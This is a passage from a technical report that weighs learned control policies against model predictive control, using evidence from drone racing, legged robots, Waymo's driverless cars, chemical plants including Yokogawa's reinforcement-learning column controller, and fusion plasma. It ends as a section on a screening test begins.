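Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, redesigned contouring control for the same course. Their optimizer keeps the drone inside a virtual tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrow at each one. The drone can take shortcuts within the tunnel because the tunnel, rather than the path, now prevents collisions. Krinner and colleagues also fitted a correction to the drone's model from flight data and used an automatic search to choose the controller's eight weights based on lap time.

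On the real drone, this optimizer completed every run at 5.38 seconds a lap, about as fast as the learned policy. Without the fitted correction, it still completed every run, at 5.41 seconds a lap. The older contouring method, given the same automatic search, completed only 59% of its runs, so most of the gain in reliability came from the tunnel.

The result of 100% against 85% is less conclusive than it sounds because it is based on ten flights. A controller that completes 85% of its runs would complete ten in a row about one time in five. The figures for the learned policy also come from the earlier study.

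Krinner and colleagues prove that, with hard limits, their planning problem always stays solvable and the drone never leaves the tunnel. In flight they replaced those limits with a steep penalty, because a real-time solver can fail when a small disturbance puts the drone just outside the tunnel. The guarantee therefore did not apply to the drone that finished all its runs. An operator can still narrow the tunnel for safety or widen it for speed without retuning anything, which is one advantage of a written problem.

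The missing combination in Song and colleagues' experiments arrived in 2025. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, gave the gate-progress objective to an optimizer that doesn't need smoothness. It generates thousands of random variations on its previous plan, simulates each one, and averages them with weights

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-J_m/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{-J_i/\lambda}}$$

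where $J_m$ is the cost of variation $m$ and a small $\lambda$ gives nearly all the weight to the cheapest. The method only has to evaluate the cost, so jumps in the objective do no harm.

With this solver, the contouring objective was faster than gate progress on two of three simulated courses (10.26 seconds against 11.16 for three figure-eight laps, for instance) and slightly slower on the third, the Split-S. On a real drone flying a simple circular course, gate progress took 6.56 seconds and contouring 7.13. A conventional solver running the contouring objective beat both, at 5.84 seconds, partly because the drone's onboard computer could handle only a quarter of the random plans that the first solver used in simulation. These flights show that an optimizer can pursue RL's objective in real time, but not that it becomes as robust as the learned policy, because no learned policy was flown.

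Another approach puts the optimizer inside the policy. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the cost weights of a small model predictive controller, which then computed the commands. The combination had little effect on ordinary races, as real-drone results on the Split-S course show.

| Controller | Lap time | Runs completed |
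|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking with capped thrust, from earlier work | 6.12 s | 100% |
| Contouring control, as tested by Song and colleagues | 5.54 s | 50% |
| Contouring control with a tunnel, Krinner and colleagues | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy, Song and colleagues | 5.35 s | 85% |
| Learned policy, Romero and colleagues | 5.39 s | 85.7% |
| Network that sets an MPC's costs, Romero and colleagues | 5.40 s | 87.5% |

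The last two percentages could come from as few as seven and eight flights, so they are effectively equal. The hybrid's advantage appeared in situations missing from its training. In a simulated dive through a gust with a force of one and a half times the drone's weight, the hybrid completed 83% of runs, compared with 6.5% for the plain network and none for an MPC that tracked a trajectory. Adding wind to the training simulator might have helped the plain network too.

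The hybrid took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 21 minutes for the network. It is also only partly transparent, because a network changes the objective at every step, although the model and motor limits are explicit. This kind of MPC can't accept limits on position, so it couldn't be required to stay inside a tunnel. *CA-AC-MPC* (2026) uses a faster solver that lets the MPC plan further ahead, but training failed to converge when the plan reached ten steps.

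A learned controller can also outperform an optimizer simply by computing faster. In the drone races in *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), a planner that anticipated its opponent's reactions beat an ordinary MPC at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at high speeds because it took too long to compute. A learned version with the same objective ran about 14 times faster and beat both, in simulation and on real drones.

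Recent papers still disagree about whether learned controllers or optimizers perform better. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of their grip and thrust, ahead of the best MPC. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring optimizers as more consistent than RL in real flights, at similar lap times. In car racing, *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) mentions an earlier learned policy that failed to beat optimizers even after further training on the real car.

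Both kinds of controller keep improving. *DQ-MPCC* (2026) cut a contouring optimizer's fastest simulated lap time by 6.7%. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026), three learned policies flew 27 real races, totaling 252 laps, without a crash. That is much better evidence of reliability than the 2023 flights, in which 15% of runs failed. It would now be out of date to claim that learned racing policies are inherently crash-prone or that optimizers can't keep up with them.

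### Why rough ground is hard for an optimizer

A flying drone obeys fairly smooth equations. A walking robot's equations change abruptly every time a foot lands, slips or lifts. If $\phi$ is the gap between a foot and the ground and $\lambda$ is the force between them, then

$$\phi\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \phi\,\lambda=0$$

The last condition means the ground pushes on a foot only when the two touch. Four feet can be on or off the ground in 16 combinations, so a plan with ten time steps has $16^{10}$ possible contact sequences, or about a trillion.

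Most fast solvers avoid this search by following slopes, but they can miss useful contacts. When a foot hovers two centimetres above a stair, lowering it by a millimetre changes no force. The slope is zero, so the solver doesn't lower the foot, even if standing on the stair would prevent a fall. *DiffContact* (2026) explains that solvers of this kind tend to stay close to the sequence of contacts they started with. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) points out that even exact models can perform poorly if the optimizer handles contact badly, and that neural networks trained on contact data often reproduce the abrupt changes that occur at contact.

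RL avoids both difficulties. According to *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), most current policies command the joints without explicitly choosing a sequence of contacts. The simulator computes which feet touch the ground, and training makes the actions that kept the robot upright more likely. The falls during training all happen in simulation, before the policy runs on a real robot.

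Online optimization can still handle contact. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025), a standard MPC algorithm made a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and controlled a full-sized humanoid, both in real time. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) notes that learning, meanwhile, has had limited success with heavy-limbed, high-inertia quadrupeds.

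### Direct comparisons on legs

Few studies have tested RL and MPC on the same legged robot. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) did so in simulation, with a dog-sized quadruped walking straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. After a forward shove of 150 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds, the robot strayed 0.4 metres under the learned policy and 0.65 metres under MPC. It also steadied itself about a quarter of a second sooner under the learned policy and used less energy. But MPC recovered from larger shoves, and the learned policy had trouble on terrain it had not been trained on.

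Neither controller was a strong example of its kind. The policy trained for one million steps, compared with 200 million for Kunapuli and colleagues' drone policy. The MPC used the simplest sampling method, which tries random plans and keeps the best. The comparison is most useful as a warning that the ranking can reverse with the size of the shove, so a test with moderate disturbances may pick the controller that does worse under severe ones.

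Other researchers combine learned controllers with optimizers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate motions calculated by an optimizer. On rough ground outdoors, the policy was less sensitive to modelling errors than model-based controllers and in some cases outperformed them. In *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya (2025) observe that learned policies often settle on one gait for every speed. They added an optimizer that chooses the gait as the robot walks, which cut energy use by up to 36% in simulation. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) ran a hybrid controller outdoors over gravel, ramps and stairs.

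### What a commercial robot uses

Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites, has walked more than 250,000 kilometres. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company introduced learning to the robot. The older controller ran dozens of model predictive controllers (MPCs) at once, each with a different pattern of steps, and used a scoring rule to pick the best plan in under a millisecond. Spot went hundreds of hours between falls on average.

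This worked well but used a lot of computing power. Whenever engineers changed the scoring rule to prevent one kind of fall, they risked causing others. Boston Dynamics therefore trained a policy to take over the part of the stepping strategy that was hardest to program, and kept the existing model-based controller for the rest. The company says Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery ground, but gives no new figure for the time between falls.

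Boston Dynamics' testing of Spot shows how much experience is needed to establish that a new policy reduces falls. After the simulations, the company ran new policies on its own fleet, which walks for more than 2,000 hours a week. If Spot fell once every 300 hours under the old policy, the fleet would have about seven falls a week, and a policy that halved the risk would reduce that to three or four. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so a convincing test would take the fleet several weeks, and few university laboratories could run one.

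Boston Dynamics says the hybrid also inherits most of the model's limitations, and the company is testing other designs for tasks such as climbing boxes over 70 centimetres high. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, the neural policy in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) makes the robot run at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. This is a remarkable gain but weak evidence against optimizers, because a company sets an inspection robot's top speed for reliable work, not to find out how fast an optimizer could make it run.

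### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in US cities, are the largest deployment of learned decision-making in a role where failure can kill. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes neural networks that combine data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, predict what other road users will do, and generate a proposed path for the car. Learning is therefore used to choose actions as well as to perceive the road. The networks also produce an explicit description of the scene, including objects and the road layout, which a further layer uses to check the proposed path. In this report's terms, Waymo has an opaque policy with a check behind it, but outsiders can't tell from Waymo's account how much the check would catch.

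Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). That distance is still short for comparing deaths, because Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles, and human drivers would therefore have had only three or four.

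Driverless cars are compared with human drivers because people do the driving now, and because there is no optimizer-based system without learned parts to compare them with. A model predictive controller (MPC) needs a starting state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and no engineer has managed to write rules that extract this reliably from camera images. Any modern driverless car therefore needs learned perception, whether an optimizer or a learned controller chooses its path.

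The record is therefore a strong reason to let these cars replace human drivers on the kinds of road they have covered. A rule that kept every opaque policy out of safety-critical roles until someone could explain its decisions would have left the driving to humans, the more dangerous option, and people would have been hurt as a result. Defenders of optimizers have to accept this case as an exception to any blanket ban on opaque policies.

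But the 82% figure doesn't show whether a learned planner drives more safely than a transparent one. To find out, a company would have to keep the learned perception, give the same description of the scene to a learned planner and to an optimizer with written limits, and compare them in the same situations. If the optimizer did equally well, most of Waymo's advantage would come from sensors that see in every direction and a driver that never drinks or tires, and the opaque planner would add risk for no benefit. If the optimizer did worse, the evidence for a learned planner would be far stronger than any from drone racing.

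Averages can hide individual failures, as the events of November 2026 show. Fortune reports that several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

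If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may not, but cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake. A fleet can therefore have far fewer crashes than people do and still carry a risk of many failures at once. A written rule against entering closed roads would be easy to add and inspect, but it would work only if the perception system recognized the closure. The regulator's remedy restricted where the cars could go, which did not require understanding the networks. Repairing the software can take longer. By the end of the month, Waymo had announced two recalls and had a fix for only one, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), from the car news site Carscoops.

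## Evidence from chemical plants and other industrial processes

Chemical plants, unlike driverless cars, can operate without learned perception, and they used model predictive control (MPC) decades before robots did. A learned policy in a chemical plant therefore has to outperform a method that engineers already know how to build, or do something that method can't.

### Why process industries adopted MPC first

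Engineers in French industry and at Shell developed MPC for refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s. In *A Survey of Industrial Model Predictive Control Technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of the 1990s, with refining far ahead of any other industry. The method suited these plants partly because they are slow. A distillation column can take hours to respond to a change, so even an early computer had time to solve a planning problem between decisions. MPC also suited them because their variables affect one another. More steam at the bottom of a column changes its temperature, pressure and liquid level together, and separate PID loops can work against each other.

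The main attraction was money, because a plant often earns most when it runs close to a limit. Suppose a reactor produces more as it gets hotter but must stay below 327 K, and its temperature varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1 K. To exceed the limit only about 2% of the time, the average must be two degrees lower, at 325 K. A controller that halves the variation lets the operator raise the average to 326 K. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, likewise says that advanced process control, the industry's term for MPC and similar software, lets a plant run nearer its limits by reducing deviations.

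The consequences of crossing a limit depend on the limit. If the product fails its specification, the plant has wasted fuel, labour and time. If a protection system trips, production stops until the unit can restart. The worst case is a runaway reaction, which heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it. In 2007, one destroyed a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the cooling system, which had no backup, had probably failed.

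### A reactor that heats itself

The standard textbook example of this danger is the continuous stirred-tank reactor. Liquid containing a substance A flows into a tank, a mixer stirs it, and A turns into B and releases heat. Liquid flows out at the same rate, and cooling water runs through a coil in the tank. The reactor has two state variables, the concentration $C_A$ of unreacted A and the temperature $T$, and the controller has one input, the temperature $T_c$ of the cooling water. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, use equations equivalent to these:

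$$\frac{dC_A}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}\,(C_{Af}-C_A)-w$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}\,(T_f-T)+\beta\,w+\kappa\,(T_c-T)$$

In each equation, the first term is the effect of fresh liquid arriving with concentration $C_{Af}$ and temperature $T_f$, at a flow $q$ into a volume $V$. The second is the reaction, which uses up A at a rate $w$ and warms the tank by $\beta$ for each unit of A it uses. The last term in the temperature equation is the cooling, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the coil cools the tank. The reaction rate depends on both state variables:

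$$w=k\,e^{-E_A/RT}\,C_A$$

where $k$, $E_A$ and $R$ are constants.

The exponential makes the reactor hard to control. With the usual textbook constants, warming the tank from 325 to 335 K makes the reaction 2.2 times as fast at the same concentration. The faster reaction releases more heat, which speeds it up further. Whether this feedback dies out depends on how the extra heating compares with the extra heat loss. The table gives both for a one-degree rise in a reactor that starts in balance.

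| Reactor temperature | Extra heating by the reaction | Extra loss to coolant and fresh liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 325 K | 2.2 K per minute | 3.1 K per minute |
| 340 K | 5.1 K per minute | 3.1 K per minute |
| 350 K | 7.5 K per minute | 3.1 K per minute |

At 325 K, a small temperature rise increases heat loss more than heat production, so the reactor returns to balance without control. At 340 and 350 K, a small rise causes a further rise, even allowing for the extra A that the faster reaction consumes, and a small fall can extinguish the reaction. At 350 K, a deviation doubles about every 15 seconds unless the controller acts.

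In PC-Gym's main task, the controller sets the cooling water temperature between 295 and 302 K every 25 seconds for 25 minutes, to hold the concentration at 85%, then 90%, then 87% of the feed concentration. With the textbook constants, these concentrations correspond to reactor temperatures between about 322 and 327 K, where the reactor is stable by itself. A good score is therefore evidence of accurate tracking, but very little evidence of whether the controller can prevent a runaway.

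### How close learned policies came to an oracle

Bloor and colleagues trained three RL algorithms, PPO, SAC and DDPG, on four processes. DDPG is related to SAC but learns a single best action for each state instead of a range of actions to pick from at random. Besides the reactor, the processes were an extraction column, a crystallizer and a set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. In the extraction column, a dissolved substance moves between liquid and gas as they flow past each other in five stages. The crystallizer grew potassium sulphate crystals, and the controller had to regulate their average size and the spread of sizes by changing only the temperature.

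Each policy was compared with an oracle, a nonlinear MPC that knew the exact state of the process, and was trained on the same objective as the oracle. The table gives the optimality gap, which is the oracle's median score minus the policy's, rescaled so that the processes can be compared. A gap of zero means that the policy matched the oracle. The gaps are not percentages.

| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
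|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystallizer | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

On the reactor, all three policies came close to the oracle. On the extraction column, SAC almost matched the oracle by varying both the liquid and gas flows, while the oracle kept the gas flow constant. PPO held the wrong concentration throughout. All three policies badly overshot the target crystal size in the first ten hours.

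The water tanks were the hardest, probably because actions take effect late. Each pump sends 20% of its flow directly to the lower tank on its own side and 80% to an upper tank that drains into the lower tank on the opposite side. A policy therefore has to learn that each pump mostly controls the opposite lower tank, and only after a delay. Arroyo and colleagues attributed RL's trouble with houses that store heat in their floors to the same kind of delay.

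These gaps are a poor estimate of RL's best performance. Bloor and colleagues trained each policy with the default settings of a standard software library, one seed and 50,000 steps. They considered that budget large for such problems, but the drone policy that Kunapuli and colleagues tested was trained for 4,000 times as many steps. A single seed can't show whether DDPG's lead over SAC on the reactor would hold in another training run. The repeated tests don't settle this, because they measure how much sensor noise affects one finished policy. Simulation was also essential, because 50,000 steps amount to two weeks of operation for the reactor but almost six years for the extraction column, which takes one step an hour.

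The oracle's unattainable knowledge biases the comparison in the other direction, against the policies, which worked from noisy measurements. Bloor and colleagues did not test an MPC with a fitted model and ordinary sensors, which would have scored lower than the oracle, so the gaps can't show whether any policy would lose to an MPC that a plant could install. They also did not test a PID loop, whose accumulated-error term is meant to remove the lasting offsets that several policies showed. For the crystallizer, the oracle planned only two hours ahead in a 30-hour run, so a controller that planned further ahead might have beaten it.

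A separate test ran the reactor closer to the dangerous part of its range. The controller had to hold the temperature at 340 K while the incoming liquid suddenly became warmer or cooler. SAC and DDPG trained on inlet temperatures between 330 and 370 K, which they could measure, but both still missed the setpoint by a clear margin. Within that range, SAC did better, with an average gap of 77 against DDPG's 139 (on a different scale from the table). When the inlet jumped to 375 K, five degrees beyond the training range, SAC's gap rose to 525 and DDPG's to 408. SAC had learned to respond forcefully, and its response now sent the reactor temperature sharply upwards. An engineer comparing the two in training conditions would have chosen SAC, which did worse at 375 K.

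### The cost of treating a limit as a penalty

Bloor and colleagues also tested whether a policy could keep the reactor between 321 and 327 K while following concentration setpoints. They trained one DDPG policy on the ordinary reward $r$ and another on

$$r_{con}=r-\lambda\sum_i \max(0,\,g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the amount by which the reactor exceeds limit $i$. With $\lambda=1$, the policy loses one point of reward for each unit of excess. They reported a violation rate of 0.0727 for the ordinary policy, 0.0003 for the one with the penalty, and zero for the oracle.

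These rates look like shares of steps, although Bloor and colleagues define them as the share of runs with any violation. They made 50 runs, so the lowest possible rate above zero under their definition is 0.02. If each run had 60 steps, as in the main task, there were 3,000 steps in total, and the reported rates of 0.0003 and 0.0727 would then be 1 and 218 steps. On that reading, the penalized policy broke a limit in one run out of 50, or 2%.

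The share of steps with a violation is the more useful measure for product quality, since a brief excess spoils little, but the share of runs with a violation matters more when exceeding the limit can trigger a protection system and shut the plant down. The ordinary policy's 218 violations would have affected at least four runs and possibly all 50.

The penalty worked well for such a simple change, and a larger $\lambda$ or an algorithm designed for constraints might have removed the last violation. However, the penalized policy's score was 0.016 below the oracle's, and Bloor and colleagues conclude that the policy was more cautious than necessary. A designer has to find by trial and error how cautious each value of $\lambda$ makes the policy, whereas an MPC takes the 327 K limit directly as a constraint.

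### Using RL to tune a readable controller

Much of the difficulty disappears if RL adjusts a controller that engineers already understand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used a PID controller as the policy, so training changed only its gains, and tested it on a real pair of water tanks. A PID loop has three gains to learn, while the default PPO network for the stirred-tank reactor has about 4,500 parameters, and nobody can say what any of them does. The tuned loop also runs on the control hardware that plants already own.

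Fixed gains limit a PID controller on a strongly nonlinear plant, because a gain that suits the reactor at 325 K may be too weak at 345 K. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), Bloor and others put a PID controller inside the learned agent. A neural network sets the gains based on the state, and the PID formula uses them to compute an action. In simulations of the stirred-tank reactor, the combination followed setpoints better than either a plain network or a PID controller with fixed gains, including setpoints outside the training range. It also needed less training data than a standard deep RL agent, because it did not have to learn feedback control from scratch.

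Manufacturers make many products, including most drugs and specialty chemicals, in batches. A batch reactor has no steady state for a PID loop to hold, so operators follow a recipe. Brandner and Lucia give a simple one for a tank: start the pump at a feed rate $\Theta_1$, wait until the level reaches $\Theta_2$, stop the pump for a time $\Theta_3$, open the outlet valve to $\Theta_4$, and wait until the level falls below $\Theta_5$. Experts usually find such values by trial and error and then rarely change them. In Brandner and Lucia's method, a network trained by RL chooses these values based on the state of the plant, along with the gains and setpoints of the PID loops that carry out the recipe.

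The recipe needs only five decisions for an hour-long batch, while a policy that set the pump and valve directly every ten seconds would make 360. Brandner and Lucia argue that the smaller problem takes less data and makes hard limits easier to respect. In simulations of an industrial polymerization reactor, the optimized recipes approached the performance of optimal controllers that would often be too slow to run on a real plant.

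An engineer can read the five values before the batch starts and reject a feed rate that looks too high. The engineer can't see why the network chose that rate, and values that are acceptable individually can still work badly together, for instance a high feed rate with a weak gain in the cooling loop. But an operator can set a range for each value, and a chemist can judge whether the ranges are safe without knowing anything about neural networks.

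### Two valves on a column in Yokkaichi

The best-known learned controller in a working chemical plant adjusts two valves for a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR during the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, using waste heat from other processes and steam to make up any shortfall. According to Chai (2026), in the Yokogawa slides *From Automation to Autonomy*, these are the two valves that control waste-heat recovery.

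The learned controller took over work that operators had done by hand, not the work of an existing optimizer. A PID loop controlled the column's liquid level, but operators set the two valves manually. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Weather and changes in the feed kept disturbing the balance. Chai reports that earlier attempts with MPC and with rules had failed, and plant staff confirm this in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. None of these accounts explains why the attempts failed or how much work went into them. They are reasonable evidence that the job was hard for MPC, but a thorough modern attempt might have succeeded.

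Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the RL algorithm, FKDPP. It is a kernel method, which estimates the value of an action from its results in similar states, and Chai says it needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles. The engineers trained the policy entirely on a simulator of the plant. They then compared its choices with past operating records, especially from times when something had gone wrong, and retrained it if they could not explain its behaviour. Operators spent six months reading its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted before it controlled the valves directly.

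The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system, and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place throughout. Fixed rules limited what the policy could command, and operators could switch it off and return to normal control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a conference covered by Control Global that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The policy took over a regulatory control task from a person and had no role in the protection layer.

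Yokogawa's learned controller ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Operators were uneasy at first because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. They now trust it because of its record. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's strengths, but the calls suggest that the operators could not always explain what it did.

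Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also said that the same control model had stayed in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In its account of the project, however, Yokogawa says that a revised model with better stability started work in April 2022, just after a shutdown. Both statements can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but the claim that the model needed no changes is less impressive if engineers had already updated it once.

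By 2026, according to Sakura, the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. That is a long record for a learned controller. If failures occur at a constant rate, though, four years without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure every 16 months on average. The 35-day trial alone could not have ruled out one every 12 days. A four-year record is adequate if the controller has independent protection behind it, but far too short if it doesn't.

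### What the 40% steam saving measures

Yokogawa reports that the policy cut steam use by 40%. According to the 2023 announcement, the comparison was with manual control, so the figure doesn't show that RL saves more than MPC. The 40% also applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote. If that was half of the column's steam, the column's total steam use fell by 20%.

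Part of the saving may have little to do with learning. An operator with other duties who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes has to leave a margin for changes in between, and staff told Yokogawa that a person can't operate both valves at once. Any automatic controller that could hold the level while adjusting both valves together would recover some of the wasted heat. To measure how much learning contributed, ENEOS Materials would have to compare the policy with a tuned set of simple rules and a new MPC in similar weather. It has no commercial reason to do so while the current system works, and neither does Yokogawa, which produced or sponsored nearly all the published evidence.

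The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, but plant staff want it within about 2%.

Sakura's team looked for a task that PID and MPC had not solved, and he advises other plants to do the same. His advice is close to the default that defenders of optimizers propose. In this case, engineers identified an exception to that default before they saw the results, by asking where people still had to intervene.

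### Learned control as a standard function

Yokogawa (2026) announced that CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its main plant-control system, would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. These include RL-based control, which Yokogawa had previously sold as a separate service. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, reports that the policy runs as a block inside the same controller that executes the plant's PID loops, and that operators monitor it as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but a plant would need the new version and a policy trained for its own process to use the function.

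The second large site is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies run a unit that removes acid gases. Le Fil IA gives preliminary figures of 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but the summary does not identify the controller used for comparison.

The Yokkaichi project took 18 months, including half a year of human review before the policy controlled any valves. Easier installation changes the risk because plant staff who can select the same function from a menu may be tempted to shorten the review. Displaying the policy like a PID loop helps operators follow what it is doing, but its next move is still harder to predict than a PID loop's.

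### A direct comparison in fusion plasma

Some industrial and laboratory processes change much faster than a distillation column. One example is the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines this very hot gas with magnetic fields in the hope of producing energy by fusion. Higher plasma pressure gives more fusion but can make the magnetic field tear and reconnect. The plasma may then escape within milliseconds, which ends the experiment and can damage the machine.

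Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a learned policy with conventional feedback on the DIII-D tokamak. They first trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and the chance of a tear. They then used this network to train a policy that could adjust the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. The policy's reward rose with the pressure as long as the predicted chance of a tear stayed below a threshold, and became a penalty above it.

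The plasma tore and the experiment ended early under conventional feedback, which pushed the pressure towards a fixed target. A comparable plasma survived at high pressure because the learned policy changed its heating and shape as the predicted risk of tearing rose. This is a stronger case for learning than any of PC-Gym's results, because it happened on a real machine, in a process that physicists can't yet model well enough in real time from first principles.

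Only a few plasma runs support the comparison, though. Unlike the learned controller, the conventional loop received no forecast of tearing, so the experiment can't separate the value of the learned forecast from that of the learned policy. An MPC could have used the same forecasting network to search over beam power and shape, if it could finish the search in time. Its forecasts would have been just as opaque, but an operator could have lowered the risk threshold between experiments without training another policy.

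## When learning can be expected to beat an optimizer

ENEOS Materials found a use for reinforcement learning by looking for work that PID and MPC had left to people. That method needs a plant with years of operating history. For a new drone or reactor, engineers have to predict from the problem itself whether a learned policy will do better, and the second premise of the case for optimizers is that they can. There are five main reasons to expect a learned policy to win:

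1. Nobody has a model that an optimizer can use.
2. The model has errors, and they follow a pattern that a policy could learn.
3. The optimizer can't finish its calculation in time.
4. The optimizer can't handle the real objective.
5. Building the model takes too much labour.

### No usable model

The lack of a model favours learning in fewer cases than it seems to. Engineers who can simulate a plant well enough to train a policy can often simplify the simulator into equations for an optimizer, although this is hard for a walking robot, whose contacts with the ground keep changing. Without a simulator, the policy has to learn on the plant or from the plant's records. Learning by trial and error on a reactor means making mistakes on a real reactor, and records rarely cover the most dangerous conditions. So the lack of a model favours learning mainly when an accurate simulator exists in a form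 that optimizers can't use, or when mistakes on the real plant do little harm, which is not the case in most safety-critical roles.

Data-driven predictive control, which Schoellig and colleagues include in their review, is another alternative that, like PID, needs no written model. It plans ahead as MPC does, but predicts by combining recorded stretches of the plant's behaviour instead of solving equations. In the heated room, an engineer could record the temperature once with the heater off and once at full power, from the same starting conditions. The average of the two recordings is the temperature at half power. For any linear plant, sufficiently varied recordings can be combined in this way to reproduce every possible trajectory. The engineer still writes down the objective and limits, and under suitable conditions the method is guaranteed to be stable and stay within those limits.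 A strongly nonlinear plant needs extra structure, which may be as hard to find as a model.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Most plants have a usable model that is somewhat wrong. Learning can correct errors that follow a pattern, but not random ones. In the heated room, the open window made the model's prediction 0.17 °C too warm at 17 °C, and would make it 0.20 °C too warm at 20 °C. This error depends on the temperature, so a controller can learn it. If people walk in and out at unpredictable times, their body heat also causes errors, but no amount of data will let the controller predict the next one. Researchers call the learnable kind of uncertainty epistemic and the random kind aleatoric.

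Schulte and colleagues based a screening test on this distinction. An engineer can run it before training a policy, using only a model and some recordings from the plant.

The first part measures how much perfect knowledge would be worth. The software finds a range of disturbances wide enough to explain every recording, draws random disturbances from it and simulates two MPCs. The nominal MPC assumes that no disturbance will occur, and the oracle knows each one in advance. The knowledge advantage, $\kappa$, is the average share of the nominal controller's cost that the oracle saves over $n$ simulated runs:

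$$\kappa=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{c_i^{\text{oracle}}}{c_i^{\text{nominal}}}\right)$$

If the nominal MPC has a cost of 100 in each of two runs and the oracle has costs of 95 and 85, $\kappa$ is the average of 0.05 and 0.15, or 0.10. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, even perfect knowledge would barely reduce the cost, and the test ends with a recommendation to keep the MPC.

Otherwise, the second part asks whether the errors are learnable. It subtracts the model's prediction from each measurement and calculates how strongly these errors depend on the state and action one step earlier. The measure, $d$, runs from 0 to 1 and also detects relationships that aren't straight lines. Unrelated data can give a positive $d$ by chance, so the software pairs the errors from each recording with the states and actions from another, and repeats this 999 times. The threshold $q$ is the value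 that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. Learnability, $\rho$, is how far $d$ lies above that threshold, as a share of the distance from the threshold to 1:

$$\rho=\max\left(0,\ \frac{d-q}{1-q}\right)$$

In one case with purely random disturbances, $d$ was 0.097 and $q$ was 0.101, so $\rho$ was 0. In a case with a hidden pattern, $d$ was about 0.99 and $q$ about 0.37, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.98. A constant error also gives a $\rho$ of 0, by design, because an ordinary MPC can estimate a constant offset and subtract it.

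### Five trials of the screening test

Schulte and colleagues ran the test on five simulated problems, then trained policies with PPO and SAC to check its predictions. Three of the problems use a cart that balances a pole. The table shows average costs over five seeds, where lower is better, and the last column shows the number of seeds in which the better RL algorithm beat MPC.

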